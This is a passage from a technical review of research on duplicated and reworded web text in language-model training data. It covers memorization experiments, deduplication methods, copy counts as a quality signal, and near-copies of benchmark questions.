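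The AUC depended heavily on the model and the training settings. With ten exact copies, it was 0.61 for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters and close to 1 for one with 2.7 billion. The values of ρ were much more stable. They barely changed with the learning rate, were similar for the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and stayed the same even when the planted sequences were close to nonsense. This makes ρ the better figure to apply to other models, although nobody has measured it in a frontier model.

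Real reposts are more often cut than altered word by word, so Shilov and colleagues also tried deleting tokens. Copies missing the beginning or end of the sequence kept more of their effect than copies missing the same number of tokens from positions spread throughout it. With 20 tokens missing at evenly spaced positions, ρ was 0.38. The comparison suggests that a clean excerpt reinforces the wording it contains quite well. The Facebook users described earlier also left out words mainly at the ends of texts.

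Interrupting a sequence reduced memorization less than might be expected. The researchers split the sequence into pieces of 20 tokens and inserted random tokens between them. Inserting one token at each break gave a ρ of 0.83, and inserting ten gave 0.70. When they scattered the pieces separately through the training data, ρ was 0.48, so the model must have learned some of the connections between pieces despite the inserted tokens. Forum users often break up a quotation to answer it point by point, and this result suggests that the quoted text would still contribute substantially to memorization. Changing the token order had a larger effect than inserting tokens, with ρ falling to about 0.53 when a tenth of all token pairs were in the wrong order.

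#### Wording and meaning

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether altered copies aid memorization because they share the original's meaning or because they share its words. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives gave a ρ of 0.65, while replacing 10 with random tokens, which often made the text senseless, gave 0.54. Switching to random tokens lowered ρ less than replacing five more tokens with plausible alternatives, which gave 0.52.

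They then asked three models to paraphrase the planted sequences:

| Source of the nine altered copies | Four-token runs shared with the original | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 29 | 0.34 |
| 25 random replacements | 33 | 0.29 |
| 15 random replacements | 53 | 0.43 |

Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording had more effect, and text with 15 random words in it had more effect than any of the paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mainly on wording. Meaning may still contribute a little, because GPT-4o's paraphrases had a slightly higher ρ than the copies with 25 random replacements, even though those copies shared more runs with the original.

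The blogger's rewrite (e) would therefore do little to help a model memorize Carrow's sentences, except any that the blogger left unchanged. Ntumba (2026) writes in Imperial College London's press release on the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is true of light edits, but the best paraphrases contributed only about a third as much.

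#### Real duplicates and reproduction

The planted sequences were synthetic, so the researchers repeated the test with 50 passages from SlimPajama and their real altered copies. ρ was 0.71 for copies within 10 edits of the original passage, 0.67 for 21 to 30 edits, and 0.32 for 41 to 50. In the middle range, ρ was higher than for synthetic text, perhaps because real edits tend to be close together and leave longer stretches unchanged. Each passage had about 100 or more exact copies in SlimPajama, so many were probably boilerplate, and some may have been in GPT-Neo's original training data.

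A high AUC also does not mean that the model can reproduce the text. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of a sequence with ten exact copies, it produced the other 50 correctly for only 4 of 100 sequences, and the 2.7B model did so for 5. Altered copies made the continuations more similar to the original, but most were still far from exact.

### Passages that survive removal

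Liu and colleagues ran the experiment in the other direction, on ordinary web pages. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, used the following procedure:

1. Train a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu.
2. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document, give the model the first 25, and record every document for which it produces the next 25 exactly.
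3. Delete the recorded sequences from the corpus.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains, and repeat the test.

They did this for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest completed 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.

The result depended on what counted as a copy. The filters used *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The weakest filter removed only exact copies of a whole 50-token sequence, and the new models could still complete up to 40% of the recorded sequences. The strongest filter removed any stretch of text that shared 5 or more consecutive tokens with a recorded sequence, and the new models could then complete only about 1%.

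Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for text similar to a few randomly chosen sequences that had survived filtering, and found near-duplicates of every one. The sequences that survived the exact filter included a standard definition of dyslexia, a citation to a Course Hero study guide, and text from a genealogy site that repeats the same questions for each surname. The dyslexia definition resembles a reposted passage, because many pages probably quote it with small differences, while the genealogy text is a template. Liu and colleagues did not count how many survivors were of each kind, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often reposts make removal fail.

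The texts that the model could still complete after stronger filtering were mostly predictable, and many continued a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. To check this, the researchers gave the same openings to GPT-2 XL and to a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. These models also completed a larger share of the remaining texts as the filter became stronger, which suggests that a model could produce them without having memorized them. Gemini 1.5 Pro also classified more of them as patterns. The researchers found no case in which a model produced an original passage word for word without near-copies or an obvious pattern to follow.

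Part of the fall from 40% to 1% may come from training on less text, because the 5-token filter deleted about 31% of the corpus. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since 25 tokens is only about 19 words. A model that can finish one sentence of Carrow's article may be unable to produce the next paragraph.

#### Deciding whether a text was in the training data

The experiment exposes a problem with a common definition of membership, which counts a text as a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with the training data. No value of n works well. A few well-placed edits can keep a copy from matching under a 50-token rule, as in deduplication, while a 5-token rule matches huge amounts of unrelated text that shares a common phrase.

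Liu and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this. They took three texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a New York Times article, that were too recent for the models to have seen. They then fine-tuned existing models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 2,000 distorted versions of each text, and tested whether the models could complete the original. They used three kinds of distortion:

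- Replacing tokens at different positions in each version worked extremely well. Even the smallest model could complete the original after training on versions in which half the tokens were random.
- Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case usually worked too, because it changes how the software divides words into tokens.
- Showing the model only short, overlapping chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. No model did well with 25-token chunks, and only some succeeded with 100.

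In the first method, a word missing from one version appears in others, so the model can learn the whole text. The chunks together also contain every word, but the model never sees more than a small part of the text in one piece. This suggests that many short excerpts of an article, posted on different forums, would not easily teach a model to recite all of it. Scattered pieces did have a ρ of 0.48 in Shilov and colleagues' test, but raising the probability of a sequence is much easier than getting a model to reproduce all of it.

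*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes a broader definition, in which a text is a member if some training text of the same length is within a chosen number of edits of it. This would cover the altered copies that Liu and colleagues found. Someone still has to choose that number, and a full rewrite such as (e) would be outside any sensible limit. The paper also points out that a model's failure to produce a text is not evidence that the text was absent from its training data, because models do not memorize everything.

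Retraining from scratch without a given text is the usual standard for *machine unlearning*, the attempt to make a model forget part of its training data. Liu and colleagues retrained models this way, and the models could still complete some of the deleted passages. A publisher that has its text removed may therefore find that a model can still complete parts of it.

### Copies planted throughout pretraining

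Shilov and colleagues planted their text in a small collection of books and trained existing models further on it. Wei and colleagues planted text in pretraining data and trained models from scratch. They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained each size on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated web corpus. For each model with planted text, they also trained a standard model without it for comparison.

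The planted texts included passages from books, parts of recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies and test questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They also removed 7,540 documents that already contained some of the material, since these would have made the copy counts wrong. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

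For the 8 billion parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership test based on loss gave these AUCs:

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A more refined test raised the figure for book passages to 0.62 with four copies and 0.81 with 16. A test on this model would almost never be wrong with 64 copies, but Carrow's passage has four identical versions, and with that many the test would do only slightly better than guessing.

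These AUCs are much lower than those Shilov and colleagues found for similar numbers of copies. Ten copies of a sequence in their 8.8 million tokens are about 35,000 times as concentrated as 16 copies in 500 billion. Shilov and colleagues also chose learning rates to produce measurable memorization, and tested the models soon after training on the planted text. Their experiment is good evidence about the relative effect of altered and exact copies, but it greatly exaggerates how easily a large model would memorize a passage with ten copies.

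#### Dilution and timing

Wei and colleagues compared models trained on the same planted texts in a smaller and a larger corpus. On nearly all of their tests, memorization increased more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. They call this *dilution* and recommend it as a way to reduce the risk of memorizing sensitive text.

The benefit is less certain for web articles, because the experiment kept the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew fivefold. A developer who enlarges a corpus by crawling more forums and scraper sites will probably also collect more copies of the same articles. If a corpus five times the size contains five times as many copies of Carrow's article, the article's share of the corpus stays the same.

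The timing of the copies also mattered. In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues planted the texts only during certain parts of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization on these tests, although earlier versions of it had. When all the copies came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same copies were spread throughout training. So if a developer saved a collection of magazine articles for the end of training, copies in that collection would affect memorization more than copies near the beginning.

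The choice of test also affects the result. The 8 billion parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies than on passages it had not seen. A test of whether the model could reproduce the text showed no difference until there were 16 copies. A publisher and a developer could therefore disagree about whether the same model had memorized an article, even though both cited valid measurements.

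Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorize popular books better than less popular ones, because other pages in the corpus are more likely to discuss popular books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1 billion parameter models and only a slight one in the 8 billion parameter models. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who studies memorization with obscure or invented text, although the popular books were all old enough to be in the public domain.

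#### Paraphrased facts

Wei and colleagues also trained two models on GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrases of the biographies and of some test questions. The models could still supply many of the personal details, so they had learned more than a fixed string of words. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases answered more accurately than the one trained on the same number of exact copies.

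Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases had little effect, but they measured how well a model retained a particular sequence of words. The biography test measured whether a model could give a fact when asked in a new way, so the two findings need not conflict. Similarly, someone who has read ten accounts of an event may remember what happened better than any of the sentences. The rewrite (e) could therefore barely improve the model's memory of Carrow's prose but still strengthen its association between the ferry and 40,000 passengers.

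Paraphrases did not always help. A model trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, failed to answer the original questions. The biographies were short lists of attributes in simple sentences, which are probably easier to learn from varied wording than the facts in a magazine article. More capable models may also treat texts with the same meaning more like exact duplicates, but these experiments are too small to test this.

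### Predicting what a model will memorize

A model memorizes some passages and not others even when they appear the same number of times in its training data, and several recent studies try to predict which. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million sequences at a time from six collections, including web pages, books, emails and conversations with chatbots. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model could produce its second 50 tokens from the first 50, and excluded sequences the model could complete before fine-tuning. For Pythia 1.4B, the share memorized ranged from 0.015% for web pages to 4.6% for emails.

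Duplication strongly predicted memorization of conversations and emails. A classifier using only the number of copies and how well the text compressed separated memorized conversations from others with an AUC of about 0.95. For emails, the AUC was about 0.88 with two of the models. Both kinds of text contain many templates, so this correlation alone doesn't show that duplication causes memorization, which injection experiments are meant to test.

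Borkar and colleagues also tested predictors other than duplication. They removed near-duplicates from the classifier's data and measured how unlikely each sequence was under the original model and how easily a single training step reduced its loss. In most cases the AUC was still at least 0.9. This might help a developer find risky passages that a duplicate detector had missed. Removing the sequences with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuning again substantially reduced memorization, with almost no loss in general performance.

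In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied how memorization develops during pretraining by breaking down the changes in a model's loss on sequences it eventually memorized, some repeated many times and some rare. For the repeated sequences, training on other text often pushed the model in a conflicting direction and caused forgetting. Eichin and colleagues suggest that this is why such sequences need so many copies. This forgetting would also help explain why the *Hubble* models forgot text they had seen only early in training.

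In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined *redundancy*, meaning how much of a text a reader could predict from the rest. Using about 10,000 sequences from The Pile, they found that around 79% of those memorized by Pythia models were low in redundancy. Inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens in the prompt lowered the score for memorized sequences by 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by only 0.01 for other sequences. If this applies to articles, a test that prompts a model with a slightly garbled excerpt could miss text that the model would complete if given the exact wording.

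The study is weaker as evidence about copying. The researchers conclude in the abstract that more redundant content is easier to memorize, which conflicts with the 79% figure. They also report that extra repetition hardly changed the scores of memorized sequences, but they had defined those sequences by their high scores, so there was little room for an increase. Similarly, scores near zero could not fall much when the prompt changed.

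### Larger models and real articles

The largest model in these studies has 14 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably much larger. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, Borkar and colleagues found that the share of memorized sequences grew as N^0.39 to N^0.83, depending on the collection, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore memorize between 2.5 and 6.8 times as many sequences. These exponents come from fine-tuning models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in much larger models or apply to pretraining.

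Llama 3's developers also used a larger corpus, with 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* corpus. More parameters increase memorization and more unrelated text reduces it, so a developer can't assume that a frontier model will memorize a passage at the same number of copies as an 8 billion parameter model. GPT-4 has reproduced long passages from newspapers, but OpenAI has not published how many copies of those passages were in its training data.

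None of the experiments planted anything quite like the forum post (c), which contains 300 words of a real article among 200 words of someone else's. Shilov and colleagues inserted their sequences into the middle of books, but the sequences were only 100 tokens long and most were synthetic. Wei and colleagues used passages from real books, but planted each one as a separate document, with markers at both ends. A closer test would take unpublished articles, randomly assign each to appear in full, as an excerpt in a forum post, or not at all, and vary the name above the text. Few research groups could afford this test, even at 8 billion parameters, since Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 graphics processors for their models.

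## Pretraining comparisons with and without duplicates

Developers who remove duplicates usually care more about how good a model is overall than about whether it can recite one article. To measure how removal affects overall quality, they train models that differ only in their data, for example one on a corpus with duplicates and one on the same corpus without them. Both models train on the same number of tokens, so every token of repeated text takes the place of a token the model hasn't seen.

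Researchers then compare the models by measuring their loss on *held-out* text, which is text excluded from training, or by testing them on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The experiments that measured loss found that repetition is harmful, but some of those that used benchmarks found that removing every extra copy produced worse models.

### The cost of exact repetition

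*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reported that repeating a small fraction of the training data could severely damage a model if the number of repeats was in a certain range. However, models of every size trained on the same amount of text, so the small ones saw much more text than is usual for their size and the large ones saw less.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths in proportion to each model's size. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, with between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that the model saw once. The other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that it saw R times each, shuffled in among the rest.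 If the model trains on T tokens in total, the pool contains

0.1 × T / R tokens

The researchers kept repeats at 10% of the training tokens and changed R, the number of times the model saw the repeated text. The largest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion in total, so 690 million were repeats. These could be 69 million tokens seen 10 times, or 6.9 million tokens seen 100 times.

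The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At the worst point it was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition. But loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so even a small increase is expensive to make up. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted this curve to the runs without repetition that used 20 tokens per parameter:

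L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

C is computation, measured in arithmetic operations. The largest model used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.93. With the most harmful number of repeats, its loss was about 3.01, which the curve reaches with 67% as much computation. By this measure, repeating a tenth of the data wasted about a third of the computation. The waste was 19% for the smallest model at the same number of tokens per parameter.

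The figure of 67% is less certain than the existence of a peak, because the researchers fitted a three-parameter curve to six runs and trained only one model for each setting.

The middle is worst, plausibly because the pool is too large to memorize without using much of the model's capacity, and the model sees it often enough to distort what it learns. If the model saw each document only a few times, the extra copies would have little weight. If it saw a tiny pool thousands of times, it could memorize the pool with little capacity.

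Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression, a much simpler model, when the model was given only some of the variables that determined the outcome. The missing variables act like random errors. In separate examples these errors partly cancel, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of examples, r. Copies of one example all have the same error, so the variance grows as r². Ten copies therefore add ten times as much variance as ten separate examples.

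Most reposted articles have far fewer than 155 copies. The copy chains in the CC-News survey had about three articles on average, and in these experiments a few repeats of a large pool did less harm than the worst case. But the peak moved to lower repeat counts as models grew. For a model with N parameters, the fitted formula is

R at the peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about seven copies, which is within the range for a popular news story. But that model would be 23 times as large as any the researchers trained. At about 62 billion parameters the formula gives one copy, which means no repetition, so it must stop holding at some smaller size.

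### Copies in other words

A deduplicated corpus still contains translations and rewrites. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, from largely the same team, examines whether these waste training too. The researchers started with *gradients*, the directions in which training would change the model's parameters to reduce its loss on each document. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, training on the second mostly repeats the effect of the first.

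The researchers took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu and made several altered versions of each. Some had light damage, such as 5% of the characters replaced, 5% of the words deleted, or every other letter capitalized. Others were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each document and its altered versions, and compared it with the similarity for unrelated English documents.

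In the weaker models, the gradients for some altered versions were no closer to the original's than those of unrelated documents. Language and capitalization mattered more than content. In more capable models, altered versions were consistently closer than unrelated documents. The same change occurred over the course of training a single model, and it took fewer steps in larger models. A translation of Carrow's article could therefore be almost new material for a small model and partly redundant for a large one.

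The researchers did not test paraphrases, so they have no direct result for the blogger's rewrite (e). A paraphrase shares more wording with its source than a translation does, so its gradient is probably at least as similar to the source's. But a text isn't equivalent to an exact copy just because its gradient is closer to the source's than an unrelated document's is.

#### Near neighbours in a large corpus

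To find out how common such texts are, the researchers converted about 192 million FineWeb-Edu documents to vectors with an embedding model, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour.

Neighbouring documents get closer as a sample grows, because there are more documents to choose from. The gap between them shrank at a predictable rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the faster shrinkage began at about a tenth of the size. A developer who checks a small sample for semantic duplicates could therefore badly underestimate how many there are in the full corpus.

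The tests on rewritten news articles showed that two documents can have close vectors without one being a version of the other. For example, some of the near neighbours in FineWeb-Edu may be separate explanations of the same school topic.

#### Training on a limited pool

The ideal test of the effect on training would use models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates. The team couldn't train models that large, so it used exact repeats as a worst case. It made pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents and trained models on random draws from each pool, so the same document could come up more than once. The models covered the same range of sizes as those in the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues.

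A limited pool made little difference to the small models, but the loss of the larger ones rose further and further above that of models with practically unlimited text. This is partly because larger models train for longer. With 20 tokens per parameter, a 344-million-parameter model draws from the pool about ten times as often as a 34-million-parameter one, so it sees each document more often. A developer who tests a repetitive corpus on small models may therefore not notice a problem until the main training run.

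The team summarized the effect of redundancy with a formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated documents that would give as much independent training signal:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents the model trains on, and K is the number of different contents among them, all equally common. The value ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how similar the gradients of two documents with the same content are after subtracting the part that all documents share. A given document has the same content as about (n − 1)/K of the others, and each of those repeats a fraction ρ of its signal.

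Suppose a model trains on 1,001 documents that cover only 100 different contents. Each document then has ten others with the same content, on average:

| ρ | Calculation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 / 1 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 / 2 | about 500 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 / 6 | about 167 |
| 1 | 1,001 / 11 | 91 |

As n grows, the effective size approaches K/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, rewrites of those 100 contents can never be worth more than 200 unrelated documents, however many rewrites there are. Because ρ rises with a model's capability, the same corpus has a smaller effective size for a more capable model.

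The formula counts everything two versions share as redundant, which may be too pessimistic because varied wording can help a model learn a fact, as it did with the paraphrased biographies in *Hubble*.

### FineWeb's copies across crawls

The best-known evidence against removing every duplicate comes from Penedo and colleagues, who developed FineWeb and had expected removing them all to help. For each version of their data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters and averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

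"The FineWeb Datasets" first deduplicated all 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, working from newest to oldest and deleting from each snapshot any text that resembled text in a newer one. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. After 350 billion tokens of training, models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on the data with all its duplicates, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb, an existing corpus.

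The researchers trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept from a 2013 snapshot. They trained another on text that deduplication had deleted from the same snapshot, after removing the duplicates within that text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. When the researchers read samples, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the text that had been kept.

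This makes sense if good pages stay online longer than bad ones. A useful page from 2013 was probably still online in later years, so the crawler collected it again and deduplication deleted the old copy. A spam page that disappeared within a month had no later copy, so it stayed in the corpus. The useful page also stayed, as a single copy from a newer snapshot, but it had no more weight than the spam page.

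Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this data matched RefinedWeb's scores. The researchers suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing groups of hundreds of thousands of duplicates, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can be harmful.

However, many of FineWeb's remaining duplicates are not reposts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles that inherits FineWeb's deduplication. Its English part contains 79 million articles but only 21 million different web addresses. The average page appears almost four times because the crawler kept returning to it. If other sites are similar, FineWeb's experiment is mostly about pages that stay online for years, so it's weaker evidence for keeping copies like Marsh's.

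### Copy counts as a sign of quality

If good pages have more copies, a developer can use the number of copies without keeping the copies themselves. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus in more than 1,000 languages, does this in the following way:

1. Deduplicate each language across all snapshots, keep one document from each group, and record the size of the group.
2. Run the quality filters, and calculate what share of documents they remove for each group size.
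3. Give a weight of 10 to the group size with the lowest removal rate. During training, the model sees those documents ten times.
4. Give a weight of 1 to every group size whose removal rate is above the overall rate, and intermediate weights to the rest.

For example, suppose the filters remove 60% of all documents but only 40% of those with five copies, the lowest rate of any group. Documents with five copies get a weight of 10. A group with a 50% removal rate, halfway between the two, gets a weight of about 5.5.

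In French, the filters removed above-average shares of both the pages with no copies and the most heavily copied 0.1%. The developers found a similar pattern in most of the other languages they checked. They also trained models on documents from different ranges of group size, and the results agreed closely with the removal rates. Without this check, the method would only show that the filters keep some pages more often than others. Deduplication alone improved the models in most of the nine test languages, by amounts that varied a lot, and the weights generally improved them further.

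*K2-V2* uses fixed weights that keep rising with the number of copies:

| Copies found | Times the model sees the document |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

The *FineWeb2* developers object to this scheme because it gives the highest weight to the most heavily copied text, which they found was lower in quality. This matters little for K2-V2 because documents with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of its training mix.

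Giving the surviving copy more weight also repeats its byline. Carrow's original page, the reprint and Marsh's page form a group of three, so under *K2-V2*'s rule the model would see the article as often as it would without deduplication, but always with the byline of the copy that was kept.

#### Separating the count from the copies

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, ran the most useful comparison for settling the dispute. They started with DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens with many leftover duplicates, and reduced it to 138 billion tokens in four ways. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each sample:

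| How they chose the sample | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Choose at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Deduplicate, and keep only documents that had at least seven copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first sample has about as much repetition as the full corpus, and the model trained on it gets the MMLU score expected from guessing among four answers. The third sample has hardly any repetition because it contains under 4% of the corpus. A page that appears ten times in the corpus has about a 31% chance of being sampled at least once, but only a 5% chance of being sampled more than once. A page that appears once has less than a 4% chance of being sampled. Random sampling therefore favours duplicated pages but repeats few of them.

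The second sample, which has no such preference, did worse than the third. Both sides are therefore partly right, since the copies themselves were harmful but the number of copies helped identify good documents.

Chudnovsky and colleagues chose the documents to repeat at random, so copy count was unrelated to quality and they measured only the harm from repetition. On the web, people choose what to copy and which pages to keep online, so a developer can use copy counts to select documents and then delete the extra copies. Fang and colleagues ranked documents by copy count and a quality classifier's score, then kept one copy of each of the best. The model trained on them scored 46.1 on the average and 46.0 on MMLU.

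The size of the advantage depends on the deduplication software. Another team's deduplicated version of the corpus had an average score of 43.6, much closer to the 44.4 for random choice, although its MMLU score was still only 29.4. The copy count is only a rough guide to quality, since spam can have many copies and an excellent article in a small magazine may have none. It isn't a measure of accuracy either. The three copies of Carrow's article would raise its weight even though they all have the wrong passenger figure.

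Fang and colleagues also found that the share of duplicates grows with the amount of crawled data. Their version of DCLM-baseline built from a small crawl contained 33% near-duplicates, and their version built from 20 times as much data contained 83%. A deduplication policy that works on a small corpus may therefore leave far more repetition in a large one.

#### Repeating a whole corpus

A developer who filters strictly may run out of text and have to train on the same documents several times. Fang and colleagues compared one pass over RefinedWeb-style data with ten passes over DCLM-baseline, the tenth of that data that a classifier had scored highest. The ten passes produced the better model, provided the researchers increased *weight decay*, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes the model less likely to fit individual documents too closely.

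Repetition still lowered scores. Among models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens, one that made a single pass over different DCLM-baseline documents averaged 0.550 on 22 tests. Models that made ten passes over a tenth as much text averaged 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double that weight decay. The experiment shows that seeing good text ten times can be better than seeing mediocre text once, but not that repetition is useful when a developer has more good text.

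Leftover duplicates also matter more when a developer repeats the whole corpus, because a page with four copies then appears 40 times in ten passes. Fang and colleagues suggest that deduplication is more important in this case, but their evidence is mixed. After ten passes, the deduplicated version had a slightly higher average score (49.5 to 49.0) but a lower MMLU score (51.4 to 52.9).

### Removing repeated passages

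The comparisons so far delete or keep whole documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* also tests the removal of repeated passages from documents that stay in the corpus. The Tencent team trained models with 30 billion parameters on about 295 billion tokens from differently processed versions of FineWeb-Edu. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

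| Processing | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of every chunk | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in separate shards | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new method | 52.90 |
| The new method alone | 52.92 |

MinHash deleted 84% of the tokens, and the score went down slightly, whereas FineWeb's developers had seen a small improvement when they deduplicated all their snapshots together. All four versions with passage removal beat the original corpus, possibly because passage removal can delete a repeated menu or notice without losing the rest of the page.

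The most informative comparison is between the new method and the rule that keeps one copy, because they use the same matching and differ only in how many copies they keep. The new method scored 0.76 points higher. Most of that gap comes from Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, where the new method scored 28.1 and the one-copy rule scored 24.3. The one-copy rule did slightly better on MMLU and on one of the two mathematics tests. The new method's advantage over suffix arrays is only about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, since the team reports a single final score for each method.

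On web pages that contain code, the new deduplication method raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40 while deleting only about 11% of the tokens. The only baseline in this test was no deduplication, so a simpler method might have done as well.

Recent open projects deduplicate in different ways. *Olmo 3* removes exact duplicates from the whole corpus, but divides the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards for MinHash and 56 for removing repeated passages. Some copies survive because they are in different shards. *Fine PT-PT Web* deduplicates each source collection separately.

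The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam's developers removed near-duplicates across their entire data mixture, accepting some false matches to find more copies. From each matching pair, they deleted the lower-ranked document, based on source priority and text quality. A developer who ranked licensed newspaper archives above general web crawls could use such a rule to keep the reprint of Carrow's article and delete Marsh's page.

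### Near-copies of test questions

Benchmark scores can mislead if the training data contains the test questions. Developers try to remove these, but they mostly search for matching wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of test questions. They defined these broadly, counting a training example if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

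Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data for later training stages. They used an embedding model to find the closest matches for each question and a language model to judge which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. They also tried wording-based filters, including reconstructions of those used for several well-known models, but none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

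The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the search covered so little of the pretraining data. But the CodeForces figure could also be too high, because the judge examined up to 500 candidates for each problem and a single false match was enough to count the problem as contaminated. A second, stronger model checked the matches to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

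To measure the effect on scores, the team trained models further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested them on both halves. In the most realistic version, 10,000 training examples included four rewritten versions of each question in the first half. The researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data, so they used the rate they had estimated for MBPP. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the half they hadn't seen than models trained without the duplicates, apparently because they had learned something useful about the style of question.

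For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The gains also varied between benchmarks. In a separate test on logic puzzles, training on rewritten questions barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score by more than eight points. Training on rewritten MBPP tasks also raised the score on a different programming benchmark, which suggests that the model learned some programming in addition to the test's content. All these experiments used fine-tuning, so the effect of a few near-copies among trillions of pretraining tokens could be much smaller.

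Still, contamination complicates the case for keeping duplicates. Test questions often come from public sources that other sites copy, so a corpus weighted towards copied pages may contain more near-copies of the tests. This could explain some of the advantage of copied documents in the comparison by Fang and colleagues, and average scores cannot rule it out. A researcher could check by removing semantic duplicates of the test questions from every version of the corpus before training, or by using test questions written after the crawl.

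Measuring loss on held-out text doesn't fully avoid the problem. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept their test documents out of the training data, but they drew both sets from the same web corpus, where deduplication had probably missed some rewrites and excerpts. If Carrow's article were in the held-out set and forum post (c) in the training set, the model would have been trained on 300 words of the text used to test it.

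## Experiments on whether models treat copies as confirmation

Benchmark averages don't show how repetition affects a single claim, such as Carrow's figure of 40,000 passengers. If all the copies came from one article, they give no more reason to trust the figure than a single page would, but a model that treated every page as a separate report could become much too confident in it.

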